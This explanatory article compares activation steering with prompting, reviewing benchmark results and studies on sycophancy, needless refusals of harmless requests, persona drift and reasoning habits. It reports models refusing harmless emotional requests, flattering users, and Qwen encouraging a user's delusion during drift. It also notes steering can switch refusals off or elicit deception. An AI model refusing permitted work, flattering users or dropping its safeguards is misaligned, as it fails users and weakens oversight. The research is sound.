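# When activation steering works better than prompting

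## What are steering and prompting, and which works better by default?

The usual way to control a language model is prompting, which means writing instructions or examples into the text it reads. Activation steering instead alters the numbers the model computes while it runs, leaving the prompt and the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) unchanged. Researchers have used steering to make models more truthful, shift their tone or personality, turn refusals on and off, and shorten their reasoning. In most direct comparisons, a prompt does the same job better. Some studies report exceptions, but judging them takes some knowledge of how the two methods work and how researchers score one against the other.

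### Tokens, layers and activations

A model reads text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, a few dozen in the models discussed below. Each layer uses attention to gather information from earlier tokens, computes a result from that information and the token's own list, and adds the result to the list. The running total for each token is called the residual stream, and steering usually modifies it. An activation is the list of numbers for one token at one layer. After the top layer, the model turns the last token's activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

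An activation in these models is a list of a few thousand numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. Much work on steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that properties of text, such as a cheerful tone, correspond to directions in that space. Moving the point along the direction for cheerfulness should then make the text more cheerful, and moving it the opposite way should make the text less cheerful.

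Prompts include system prompts, which contain the developer's instructions and come before the user's text, and few-shot prompts, which show examples of the desired behaviour. How well either works depends on the model. A base model has been trained only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has also been trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation. All the comparisons in this section use instruction-tuned models.

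Prompting also changes activations, but through the model's normal computation. The words of an instruction become tokens, the layers compute activations for them, and every later token can use those activations through attention. Steering changes the residual stream directly, so it can set an activation to any value, including values that no text would produce. An internal state is prompt-reachable if some prompt produces it in the unaltered model.

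### Adding and removing a direction

The basic intervention is a sum:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation the model computed, v is the steering vector (a direction in activation space that is added or removed to change a behaviour), and α is the steering coefficient, which sets how strongly the vector is applied. The model then uses h′ in place of h for the rest of its computation. Usually the experimenter picks one layer and makes the same addition at every token of the answer.

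The simplest source for v is the difference in means. One collects activations on examples that show the behaviour and on examples that lack it, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (average of h on examples with the behaviour) − (average of h on examples without it)

The examples are often contrast pairs, meaning two inputs that differ only in the target behaviour, such as the same question with and without "Answer in lowercase" at the end.

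Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands. Two cheerful texts give (5, 5) and (3, 5), with an average of (4, 5). Two neutral texts give (2, 0) and (0, 2), with an average of (1, 1). The difference in means is v = (3, 4). While writing new text, the model computes h = (2, 1), and steering adds αv to it. The steered activation is (5, 5) with α = 1 and (3.5, 3) with α = 0.5. Setting α = −1 steers away from cheerfulness, to (−1, −3).

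Ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along a given direction. One first shrinks v to length 1, which here means dividing by 5 to get u = (0.6, 0.8), and then subtracts:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

The product h · u measures how far h extends along u. In the example it is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so ablation subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along u. Addition with a fixed coefficient moves every activation by the same amount, whereas ablation removes each activation's entire component along u and so leaves an activation unchanged if it has no such component.

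There are other ways to find a direction. One is to use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which activations vary most. Another is to use the weights of a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates examples with the behaviour from examples without it. A third is to train the vector itself, adjusting it until the model becomes more likely to produce the example answers. A fourth is to use a feature direction from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into many parts that are each rarely active.

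A difference in means picks up everything that differs between the two sets of examples, including differences nobody intended. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They built steering vectors for ten concepts from a balanced set of examples, and again from a set in which about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics. They used a method similar to the difference in means, subtracting the average across all the concepts from the average for the target concept. The skewed set produced a vector that pointed mostly along the topic (a cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 means the same direction). Its steering score, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 0.306, compared with 0.565 for the balanced set. Subtracting the topic component, with the same formula as for ablation, raised the score to 0.583. A weak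 steering result may therefore be due to the examples used to build the vector.

A single steering vector can reproduce only part of a prompt's effect, even in principle. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides that effect into two parts. A prompt moves the current token's activation at a given layer, and it also changes what later layers read from earlier tokens. A vector added to that activation can imitate the first part. Its theorem shows that for small movements, and under equal limits on size and side effects, the best vector does at least as well as the prompt's own movement, up to an error that grows with the square of the size. The vector can't reproduce the second part because it leaves the earlier tokens unchanged. In practice, one vector has to work across many contexts, but the theorem covers only a single fixed context and doesn't establish that one vector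 will be close to the best across many.

### How to score a comparison

A strong enough push along a "wedding" direction will make a model write about weddings, but the answer may ignore the question or be a string of wedding-related words with no grammar. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses another language model, GPT-4o mini, to give each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2. The concept score measures how well the answer expresses the target concept, the instruct score measures whether it is on the topic of the user's request, and the fluency score measures whether it reads as natural text. Many other studies score coherence (how fluent and internally consistent an output is) instead of fluency.

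The total is the harmonic mean of the three marks, 3 ÷ (1/a + 1/b + 1/c), and is zero if any mark is zero. A method therefore can't get a good total just by filling its text with concept words. Three marks of 2 give a total of 2. If fluency drops to 1, the total is 3 ÷ (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. If fluency drops to 0, the total is 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 1.33.

Some rated answers from the same paper illustrate this. The model had to explain natural selection while expressing positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences. With a prompt, it compared nature to a sculptor and then gave a sensible account of birds' beaks, earning marks of 1, 2 and 2 and an overall score of 1.5. With a sparse autoencoder feature, it opened with "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and praised the participants for their energy, as if reviewing a conference. Its marks were 1, 1 and 2, for an overall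 score of 1.2. With a trained vector at a low coefficient, it gave a decent explanation with a playground analogy but, in the judge's view, none of the target sentiment, so its marks of 0, 2 and 1 gave an overall score of 0. None of the marks measures whether the explanation is correct, since the instruct score covers only its topic.

### AxBench

The AxBench paper, from January 2025, remains the natural starting point because it put many methods through the same test at some scale. Wu and colleagues took short descriptions of concepts from public lists of sparse autoencoder features, 500 each for layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, two small open models from Google. Typical descriptions are "References to rental services and associated equipment" and "Layout attributes in a UI design context". For each concept, they prepared 144 training examples, half with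 the concept and half without. They then gave the model ten everyday instructions and let it write up to 128 tokens in reply to each.

For steering, the experimenters tried 14 strengths per concept, chose the best one on five of the instructions, and scored it on the other five. For prompting, GPT-4o mini wrote one prompt per concept, which told the model to include the concept even where it seemed out of place and sometimes gave examples. The experimenters used these prompts unchanged.

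| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (light fine-tuning) | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
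| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |

The prompt averages 0.894 out of 2, less than half the maximum but nearly four times the score of the difference in means. Only ReFT-r1, a vector that Wu and colleagues trained for the purpose, comes near it, and only on the smaller model. Going from 2B to 9B adds about a third of a point or more to the prompt's score but does little to improve any of the vectors' scores, presumably because the larger model is better at following instructions.

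The same benchmark also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text, and the ranking was different. The difference in means scored highest, at 0.942, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and the linear probe was next at 0.940. Yet the probe is nearly useless for steering, which shows that a direction can detect a concept very reliably without being able to make the model produce it.

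AxBench's tuning favours steering, which had 14 tries per concept against the prompt's one. Its choice of targets favours prompting, because every concept comes with a description in words and the judge marks the answers against that same description. The training examples may also be flawed, because GPT-4o mini wrote the texts that contain a concept and the Gemma model under test wrote the texts that lack it. The difference in means must then include some of the difference between the two writers, which is the sort of contamination that Xenos and colleagues found so damaging. This may explain part of the low score. Newer vectors narrow the gap. The best ones in Xenos and colleagues' paper score 0.78 on AxBench with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.84 with Gemma-2-9B, against 0.97 and 1.03 for a prompt. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports a method that compares favourably with prompting on AxBench, though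 not on more complex instructions. Other researchers have since reused AxBench's data for experiments on suppressing a concept.

### RealControlBench

AxBench tests whether a model mentions a given concept. RealControlBench, from October 2026, tests for behaviour with practical consequences and checks whether the model still completes its task. Cai and colleagues compared a prompt with five steering methods on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and with six on Gemma-2-9B. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the prompt first and the best steering method second. This comparison favours steering, because the best of several methods was picked after the results were known.

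| Task | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 95.60 / 39.30 | 90.90 / 28.00 | 89.90 / 34.00 |
| First-turn tool decision | 40.50 / 42.00 | 41.00 / 29.17 | 65.67 / 46.33 |
| Follow-up success | 24.50 / 18.25 | 20.75 / 4.00 | 45.25 / 26.50 |
| Multi-turn tool use | 9.50 / 10.50 | 4.67 / 7.00 | 1.00 / 1.17 |
| Judging an action safe or unsafe | 46.88 / 48.26 | 51.05 / 46.10 | 48.87 / 51.13 |

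In the instruction-following test, the answer had to obey a rule such as "use only lowercase" while answering the question well. The prompted model was given the rule, while the steered model was given only the question and a vector built from 100 contrast pairs with and without the rule. Prompting scored more than 55 points higher than steering on every model, even though Cai and colleagues chose each vector's layer and strength on the same 200 questions they then scored, which can only inflate steering's scores.

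Steering's success varies widely by instruction, which the averages don't show. On the lowercase rule, the four methods that push the residual stream along a dense direction succeed 79% to 89.5% of the time, close to the prompt's rate. On "answer in exactly one sentence", the best vector succeeds 71% of the time on Qwen and 13% on Gemma. On "end with the exact sentence 'Hope this helps!'", every steering method scores zero on every model. A plausible reason is that the vector pushes the same way at every token. This suits the lowercase rule, which applies throughout the answer, but a closing sentence requires the model to behave normally until the end and then produce one exact string.

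*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found the same decline with a different design. The study set each target at three levels of detail and scored the results from 0 to 4, again using a harmonic mean. When Gemma-2-9B only had to express a personality trait such as autonomy, difference-in-means steering scored 3.10 and a plain prompt scored 2.99. When it had to express the trait using a specific word such as "self-authored", steering scored 0.05 and the prompt scored 3.17. Averaged over all levels and domains, prompting scored highest on all three models tested.

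The instruction-following test also supports the lesson about detection. One of the steering methods, inference-time intervention, shifts the outputs of selected attention heads, the units within a layer that gather information from earlier tokens. It selects the heads that best reveal whether the rule was in the prompt. On Qwen, 650 of the 1,152 heads revealed the closing-sentence rule with perfect accuracy, but steering through the selected heads never produced the sentence.

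In the tool-use test, the model gets a request and a set of software tools, and must decide whether to call a tool, ask for missing information, or explain that no available tool is suitable. Steering has its best-known success in the benchmark on this test, with Qwen, which makes the right first move in 42.00% of cases with PCA and 40.50% with the prompt. Two other steering methods also score slightly higher than the prompt, at 41.33% and 41.00%. But PCA's 1.5-point lead is only nine examples out of 600, and on the other two models the prompt beats every vector by more than ten points.

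In the follow-up step, the user supplies the detail the model asked for or the tool it said it lacked, and the model should then make the call. On Qwen, the model completes both steps in 16.25% of cases with PCA steering and 24.50% with the prompt. Cai and colleagues kept the vector on during the second step, so it continued to push the model towards asking questions after the user had answered. That may account for some of the fall in PCA's success rate, though they did not test it separately.

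Steering leads on multi-turn tool use, where the model carries out a whole conversation with working tools, but success rates are so low that the lead means little. On Gemma, steering succeeds in seven conversations out of 600, against six. On the safety test, answering "safe" every time would have scored about 65% on Qwen's cases, 75% on Llama's and 86% on Gemma's, judging by the mix of labels in the data. Every method in the table, including prompting, scores well below that, so a lead of a point or two hardly matters.

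### Four checks on a reported win

Prompting works better by default, at least on open models of two to nine billion parameters and for targets that someone can put into words. A claim that steering works better in some case is convincing only if the experimenters tuned the prompt as hard as the vector and measured output quality, the result holds on other inputs and models, and a better kind of prompt would not do as well.

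Xenos and colleagues' steering method beats prompting on truthfulness, personality and emotion, often by a wide margin. On Gemma-2-9B, it scores 92.2 for truthful and informative answers, against 71.9 for prompting. But they tuned the vector's settings separately for each concept, while the prompt was a short instruction along the lines of "Focus on incorporating {concept} throughout your responses." The model scored 79.5 with neither steering nor a prompt. Since the prompt lowered the score, it is unlikely to be the best one available, and the result shows only that steering beats that prompt.

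Counting output quality can widen the gap between steering and prompting or reverse their ranking. Another part of RealControlBench tested ways to shorten reasoning on mathematics problems. On Llama, the strongest vector shortened the reasoning by 22.8% and the prompt by 29.6%, but the share of correct answers fell from 50.6% to 33.8% with the vector and only to 47.2% with the prompt. In Xu and colleagues' data, for the broadest sentiment targets on Gemma, a trained vector produced the target sentiment more strongly than a few-shot prompt (3.27 against 2.97) but scored lower once instruction following and fluency were also counted (3.21 against 3.35).

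It is hard to tell whether a steering result carries over to other problems, partly because some test sets are small. Cai and colleagues built vectors for better mathematical reasoning from one set of problems, MATH500. On held-out MATH500 problems, the best vector raised Qwen's score from 81.43% to 84.29%, while a prompt lowered it to 79.29%. On AMC 2023, none of the vectors improved Qwen's score. On AIME 2024, one vector, built with a variant of PCA, raised Qwen's score from 10.00% to 26.67%, but the same method lowered Llama's from 6.67% to 3.33%. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so those changes are a gain of five problems and a loss of one.

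A comparison can be fair to the prompt it used and still leave out a stronger one, which makes the question about better prompts the easiest to forget. On the broadest personality targets with Llama, Xu and colleagues' trained vector scored 2.97, above a plain instruction at 2.46 but below a few-shot prompt at 3.25. The few-shot prompt used three examples drawn at random from the vector's training data. Without it, the study would have recorded a clear win for steering.

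## Can steering change habits that persist when a model is told to stop?

Training can leave a model with habits that no prompt asks for. Chat models tend to agree with the user's stated opinions, which is called sycophancy, and they refuse some harmless requests. In long conversations, they can also drift out of the helpful-assistant character that their developers trained into them. An easy remedy is to add a line to the system prompt telling the model to stop. Steering is worth using if that line works only partly and a vector can correct the remaining behavior.

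The line might work only partly because training changes the weights, which the model uses to compute every token. If human raters kept preferring agreeable answers, the new weights push towards agreement in every conversation, whatever the system prompt contains. An instruction adds a push the other way, but training also determines how large that push is. Suppose that, when a user has stated an opinion, training moves the activation 6 units along a direction for agreement and the instruction moves it back 4. The remaining 2 units show up as milder flattery. A developer can reword or repeat the instruction but can't multiply its effect by 1.5. With steering, the developer can raise the coefficient until it cancels the remaining 2 units, provided the push doesn't damage the text first.

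In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured how sycophantic a model remained after being told to be neutral. Their system prompt told Llama-3.1-8B to show a neutral level of sycophancy, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the answers from −10 (extreme rejection) to +10 (extreme sycophancy). The mean rating was 6.04 and the median was 8. They then asked the model to rewrite each answer in the opposite direction. The mean fell to −5.78 after one rewrite and to −9.22 after two more. Because the model stayed sycophantic when told to be neutral but not when asked for the opposite, one failed instruction is poor evidence that prompts in general can't change a habit.

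### Sycophancy

Bohacek and colleagues also ran the most direct comparison of steering with an instruction to stop. They used 50 questions in which the user describes herself and then asks for an opinion. In one, a liberal politician from Seattle asks how serious a problem offensive speech is. A judge model checks each answer for three signs of sycophancy: validating the user, being indirect, and accepting the user's framing. The score is the share of these signs present, so a lower score means less sycophancy.

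Two system prompts adapted from earlier research scored 0.33 and 0.37, where lower is better. Persona vectors, an automated method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, scored 0.43. This method generates contrasting answers from the description of a trait and computes a steering vector from them. Bohacek and colleagues' method acts on sparse autoencoder features that grow steadily stronger as answers become more sycophantic. Its ten versions scored between 0.33 and 0.48, so the best one tied with the better prompt. The comparison includes no score for the model without prompting or steering, so it is unclear how much of the habit any method removed. The score also does not reflect some obvious faults. In the paper's example of successful steering, the model answers the Seattle politician with option C, although her question offers only A and B.

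Steering can undo much of the effect of an instruction to be sycophantic. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 300 questions with that instruction and with its opposite, and measured how much of the gap between the two steering could close. Steering during the answer closed 21.0% of the gap, steering at the prompt's tokens closed 54.5%, and doing both closed 74.9%. All three did less than swapping the instruction, which closes 100% by definition, even though each vector moved the activation twice as far along its direction as the swap did.

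Part of the explanation is that the swap changes much more than one direction. When Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu changed only the component along the answer vector to match the non-sycophantic run, they reproduced less than a third of the change in behaviour. This fits the theoretical limit that Cai and colleagues described, since an instruction also changes what the model reads from earlier tokens. But the flattery in this experiment came from an instruction, so the result doesn't show that steering removes a trained habit that persists when the model is told to stop.

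Other studies report large reductions relative to the unsteered model but don't compare steering with an instruction. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports less sycophancy in all 30 configurations. The largest drop was from 96.1% to 25.1%, on Llama-3.0-8B-Instruct.

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, steered models with vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge, which other researchers had built without any data on sycophancy. Unsteered, Gemma 2 27B chose the user's side on philosophical questions 59.7% of the time. The Skeptic vector lowered this by 9.6 percentage points, slightly more than the 8.9 points from a difference-in-means vector built for sycophancy. On Qwen 3 32B, which started at 84%, random vectors of the same size also reduced sycophancy on average, so some of the effect there may come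 from any disturbance to the model. With the Skeptic or Judge vector, Qwen still gave the right answer on all 16 true and false factual claims, so it had not simply become contrary. The comparison lacks the most natural prompt baseline, a system prompt telling the model to act as a sceptic. Since the Skeptic vector comes from answers the model gave while playing that role, such a prompt might do as well or better.

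Researchers can't always find a direction to steer along. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports failing to find one for giving in when a user pushes back. Even when steering helps, it may reduce one form of a habit and leave another. In *Beacon* (2025), steering cut sycophantic errors from 15 to 11. Errors from giving way to emotional framing fell from 7 to 2, but hedged sycophancy rose from 4 to 7. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) suggests why this could happen. Its vector for sycophantic agreement barely changed agreement with true claims, which is desirable, but it also had no effect on praise. A developer who wants to stop both would need more than one vector, but could mention both in a single prompt.

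An instruction can also fail by making the model cold. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) tested eight widely used models in conversations with five user messages and five replies, and scored sycophancy separately from warmth. A user might insist on a false claim while describing a humiliating experience, and a good reply would correct the claim and acknowledge the experience. Models instructed to prioritise accuracy over-corrected and became dismissive. We can't tell from the sycophancy scores in the steering studies above whether a vector has the same side effect.

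So far, then, the direct evidence on sycophancy gives prompting at least a tie.

### Refusing harmless requests

Steering does better on needless refusals. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) added a first-person statement of feeling before harmless requests, leaving the task unchanged. The share of these requests refused rose from 17.19% to 21.35% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 6.25% to 22.91% on Qwen3-8B. In a typical failure, the model offers reassurance but never gets to the task.

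Miao and colleagues estimated how emotional wording shifts the model's activations and steered against that shift. They compared this with a prompt that other researchers proposed in 2024 to reduce exaggerated caution. The table gives percentages for emotional requests, and lower is better throughout.

| Method | Llama: harmless refused | Llama: harmful answered | Qwen: harmless refused | Qwen: harmful answered |
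|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 21.35 | 0.00 | 22.91 | 0.52 |
| Prompt | 15.10 | 2.60 | 41.15 | 0.52 |
| Steering | 7.29 | 0.00 | 7.29 | 2.08 |

With steering, Llama refused about half as many harmless requests as it did with the prompt, and it still answered no harmful ones. The prompt nearly doubled Qwen's refusals of harmless requests, although the paper's text describes this change as a reduction and only its table shows the rise. Steering brought Qwen's refusal rate close to its rate on unemotional requests, with a small increase in harmful answers.

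The number of harmless emotional requests, out of 128, that got a real answer also rose, from 98 to 112 on Llama and from 110 to 119 on Qwen. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 58.4% to 60.3% on Llama but fell from 65.0% to 61.5% on Qwen. Of the answers that had acknowledged the user's feelings, 9 out of 30 on Llama and 18 out of 61 on Qwen lost that warmth and became purely direct.

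This is the clearest case of steering changing a trained habit more than an instruction does, but the prompt used for comparison was weak. Miao and colleagues chose the steering strength for each model on separate requests, but took the prompt from earlier work. On Llama, all of the prompt's average gain came from one of three datasets, where needless refusals fell from 34.38% to 12.50%. The prompt made no difference on another dataset and did slightly worse on the third. On Qwen, it did worse than no prompt. An instruction to acknowledge the user's feelings briefly and then complete the task would be a fairer comparison, especially since the typical failure is a reply that acknowledges the feelings and then stops.

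The vector also appears to do more than cancel the effect of emotion. Reversing the shift at its measured size cut needless refusals by only 2.60 percentage points on Llama and 4.94 on Qwen, and the larger reductions required much stronger steering. At that strength, Llama refused 7.29% of emotional requests, while the unsteered model refused 17.19% of unemotional ones, so steering must have reduced some of the caution that Llama shows without emotional wording.

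### Drifting away from the assistant

Drift differs from the other two habits because the model loses a trained behaviour it should keep. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied drift in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted the models to play 275 roles, including consultants, bards and ghosts, and averaged the activations for each role. They subtracted the mean of these role averages from the average for the model answering as itself. This difference-in-means direction is called the Assistant Axis, and a model's position along it indicates how closely the model is behaving like the default assistant.

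Lu and colleagues simulated users with other language models and ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four topics. The models stayed in the assistant range while helping with code and writing, but moved well away from it when users discussed emotional troubles or pressed them about their own awareness. The user's latest message predicted the position of the next reply fairly well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction), but it hardly predicted the change from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that training moves a model into the assistant range but only loosely keeps it there. In one conversation, Qwen encouraged a user who believed he was uncovering a new kind of mind, even after he mentioned that his family was worried.

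Their remedy, activation capping, intervenes only when the activation has gone too far from the assistant:

h′ = h − min(h · u − τ, 0)u

Here u is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest permitted value of h · u. If h · u is above τ, the minimum is 0 and the activation does not change. Suppose again that u = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), so h · u = 2. With τ = 3, the minimum is −1, and capping adds u once to give (2.6, 1.8), whose dot product with u is 3. Unlike a fixed addition, capping does not alter a reply that is already assistant-like, which should limit the damage to the model's ordinary work.

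With the best settings, capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that ask the model to adopt a harmful persona. Overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall. Lu and colleagues chose the settings from these same results, so the trade-off may be slightly worse on new prompts. Most of this evidence concerns personas deliberately put in the prompt. The evidence on gradual drift comes from a few conversations that Lu and colleagues replayed with capping on and the user's messages unchanged. In one, Qwen stopped endorsing the user's delusion, and in another it encouraged an isolated user to seek real-world connections.

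Lu and colleagues compare the capped model with the uncapped one, but not with a model instructed to remain the assistant. Their simulated conversations had no system prompt. If a reply's position depends so heavily on the latest message, a short reminder just before the reply might work well.

Two studies of reminders give some idea of what that baseline could achieve. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) measured how quickly models drift from a persona assigned in a prompt. Repeating the persona or adding a reflective reminder slowed the drift by 22% to 38%. Instructions about specific behaviours, issued only when drift passed a threshold, slowed it by 87%. These instructions are the closest prompting method to capping, since both act only after drift has begun. But keeping to an assigned persona is a different task from remaining the default assistant, and the two sets of percentages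 measure different things.

*ContextEcho* (2026), which studies long coding sessions, used a 78-token exchange as the reminder. The exchange restated the assistant's identity and demonstrated the required output format, and it improved compliance with four other formats by 8.1 percentage points. A placebo exchange with the same structure but no mention of identity improved compliance by as much, so the improvement can't have depended on restating the assistant's identity.

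### Do vectors move dispositions but not knowledge?

A broader experiment by Bas and Novak (2025) seems to show where steering should work. They steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours at layer 15 and compared the results with a one-line role prompt. A judge model scored how strongly each answer expressed the target behaviour.

| Target | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
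| Misalignment behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change how a model generally tends to respond, but can't supply the knowledge needed to impersonate a particular person. If they are right, sycophancy and excessive caution would be good targets for steering.

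Steering's two small leads disappear when relevance and coherence are included in the score. Steered answers scored 49.3 for coherence, against about 88 with prompting, and 44.0 for relevance to the user's request, against 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompting baselines. If those averages held for the personality traits alone, the harmonic mean of the trait, relevance and coherence scores would be about 56 out of 100 for steering and 85 for prompting. The paper's captions label the prompting baselines GPT and LLaMA, and one mentions LLaMA-2-70b, so the steered and prompted models may differ in at least some of the comparisons, which could also affect the scores.

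Steering's lead on personality also disappears when the prompt is better. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), few-shot and descriptive prompts beat steering on a personality questionnaire, and prompting also beat the best vector on a harder test that uses open-ended scenarios. Xu and colleagues' few-shot result with Llama is consistent with this. Steering comes closest to prompting on dispositions, but the evidence doesn't show that it does better there.

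The other half of the claim, about knowledge, needs some care, because neither a prompt that names Marie Curie nor a steering vector supplies her biography. The facts have to come from the model's weights. The prompt puts her name in the context, where the model can use it at every later token to retrieve whichever fact is relevant. The vector gives the same push at every token, as in the closing-sentence test, which may be enough for a general flavour of early physics but not for choosing the right fact at the right moment.

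Lu and colleagues' role-play experiment offers some support for this account. They gave Qwen a system prompt telling it to play an economist and asked where it came from. Without steering, it said that Alibaba had developed it. When they steered it away from the assistant persona, it invented a life story and said it was born in São Paulo. A judge might accept an invented birthplace for an economist, but would notice a false one if the model were playing Marie Curie.

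Part of the gap could also come from steering making the text less coherent. A judge can recognise neuroticism in a rambling answer more easily than a physicist's career. Bas and Novak found that a trait's expression rises and then falls as the coefficient increases. They steered at only one layer, which they acknowledge may not suit every behaviour. To separate lost knowledge from lost coherence, they would have to compare traits and public figures at coefficients that leave the text equally coherent.

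Even with those problems solved, the experiment would be weak evidence about stopping a habit, because it measures how well steering brings out a trait. A vector can bring out flattery by strengthening one form of it, but stopping flattery means suppressing every form. *Beacon* found that hedged sycophancy grew as emotional sycophancy declined. Bas and Novak also warn that the score for bringing out a trait can reward exaggeration, whereas a model that has stopped flattering must still answer normally.

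Stopping sycophancy also means working against the prompt, since the user's stated opinion triggers it. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that explicit personality cues in a prompt consistently overrode its steering vectors. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu's vectors, however, overcame much of the effect of an instruction to flatter. Even so, a vector that works on neutral questions may fail when the user has made clear which answer they would like.

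## Can steering control how a reasoning model thinks when instructions do not?

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before answering. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers and does little to shape how the model words its reasoning. The trained models still have habits, such as backtracking (dropping one approach for another), re-checking earlier steps and voicing doubt. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compared five ordinary models with five that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. On 100 tasks, the reasoning models wrote 27.6 sentences per response, compared with 14.4 for the ordinary models, and spent a larger share of them on backtracking, doubt and trying out examples. *Reasoning-Finetuning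 Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* reports a direction in the model's activations that exists before reasoning training but causes backtracking only after it.

Long reasoning takes time and money, and some of the re-checking achieves nothing. If instructions don't change how a model reasons, an obvious use for steering is to reduce that needless re-checking.

### How well models obey instructions about their reasoning

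*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) paired 300 questions with rules such as "reason only in Chinese", "use no commas" or a word limit. Each rule was applied once to the hidden reasoning and once to an explanation in the visible answer. Six open models followed the rules 15.6% of the time in their reasoning and 57.3% of the time in the answer. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, but no model reasoned in capitals or in JSON (a structured data format) when asked. When the models were told which attempts had broken the rule and tried again, compliance rose by 16.6 points on average but stayed below 45% for every model. The gain was largest for the word limit, partly because models often write less on a second attempt.

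Newer measurements vary more. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) tested eight instructions and found average compliance of 7.8% for Qwen3-32B, 2.9% for OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and 50.0% for the much larger GLM-5.2. Most failures began at the first token. Without an instruction, Qwen opens its reasoning with "Okay" with a probability of 99.89%, and an instruction lowers this only to 99.40%. For rules that the first word can break, such as writing in capitals, the instruction made compliant first tokens more likely, but their combined probability still averaged below 0.25%, far too low to change what the model writes.

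Compliance can also be improved without steering. When Van Deventer and colleagues banned "Okay" and "Alright" as opening words, compliance rose to 25.4% on Qwen and 22.5% on OLMo. Adding an example of reasoning that followed the instruction to the prompt raised it further, to 49.0% and 37.4%. Starting the reasoning with a few tokens that followed the instruction also helped, mainly with rules about style or about adding something, but it did little for rules about leaving out a given word.

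Apart from the word limit, nearly all these rules are about the form of the text. A model that can't reason in capital letters might still follow "check your work less", so the low scores don't show whether instructions can change habits such as re-checking.

### Building a vector for one habit

To build their vectors, Venhoff and colleagues had R1-trained models solve 500 tasks, including logic puzzles and questions about cause and effect. GPT-4o then labelled each passage of the reasoning by its function, such as backtracking or expressing uncertainty.

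For each backtracking passage, they averaged the activations over up to ten tokens, starting with the token just before the passage because the model may already be changing course there. They averaged these results across the examples with backtracking, subtracted the average for the whole dataset, and scaled the difference to the length of a typical activation. This is a difference in means, except that the subtracted average covers all examples instead of only those without backtracking.

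The calculation gives a candidate vector v for every layer. To choose a layer, Venhoff and colleagues estimated how much adding v would change the model's next-token probabilities:

ΔL ≈ v · (∂L/∂h)

L measures the change in those probabilities, and ∂L/∂h is how quickly L changes with each number in the activation h. The estimate avoids rerunning the model for every candidate. They chose the highest-scoring layer after excluding early layers, where the vectors mostly reflect particular words. For backtracking, this was layer 12 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and layer 29 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

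On 50 new tasks, adding the vectors made backtracking, doubt and example testing more frequent, and subtracting them made these behaviors less frequent. The experiment did not test whether the answers were right or compare steering with instructions.

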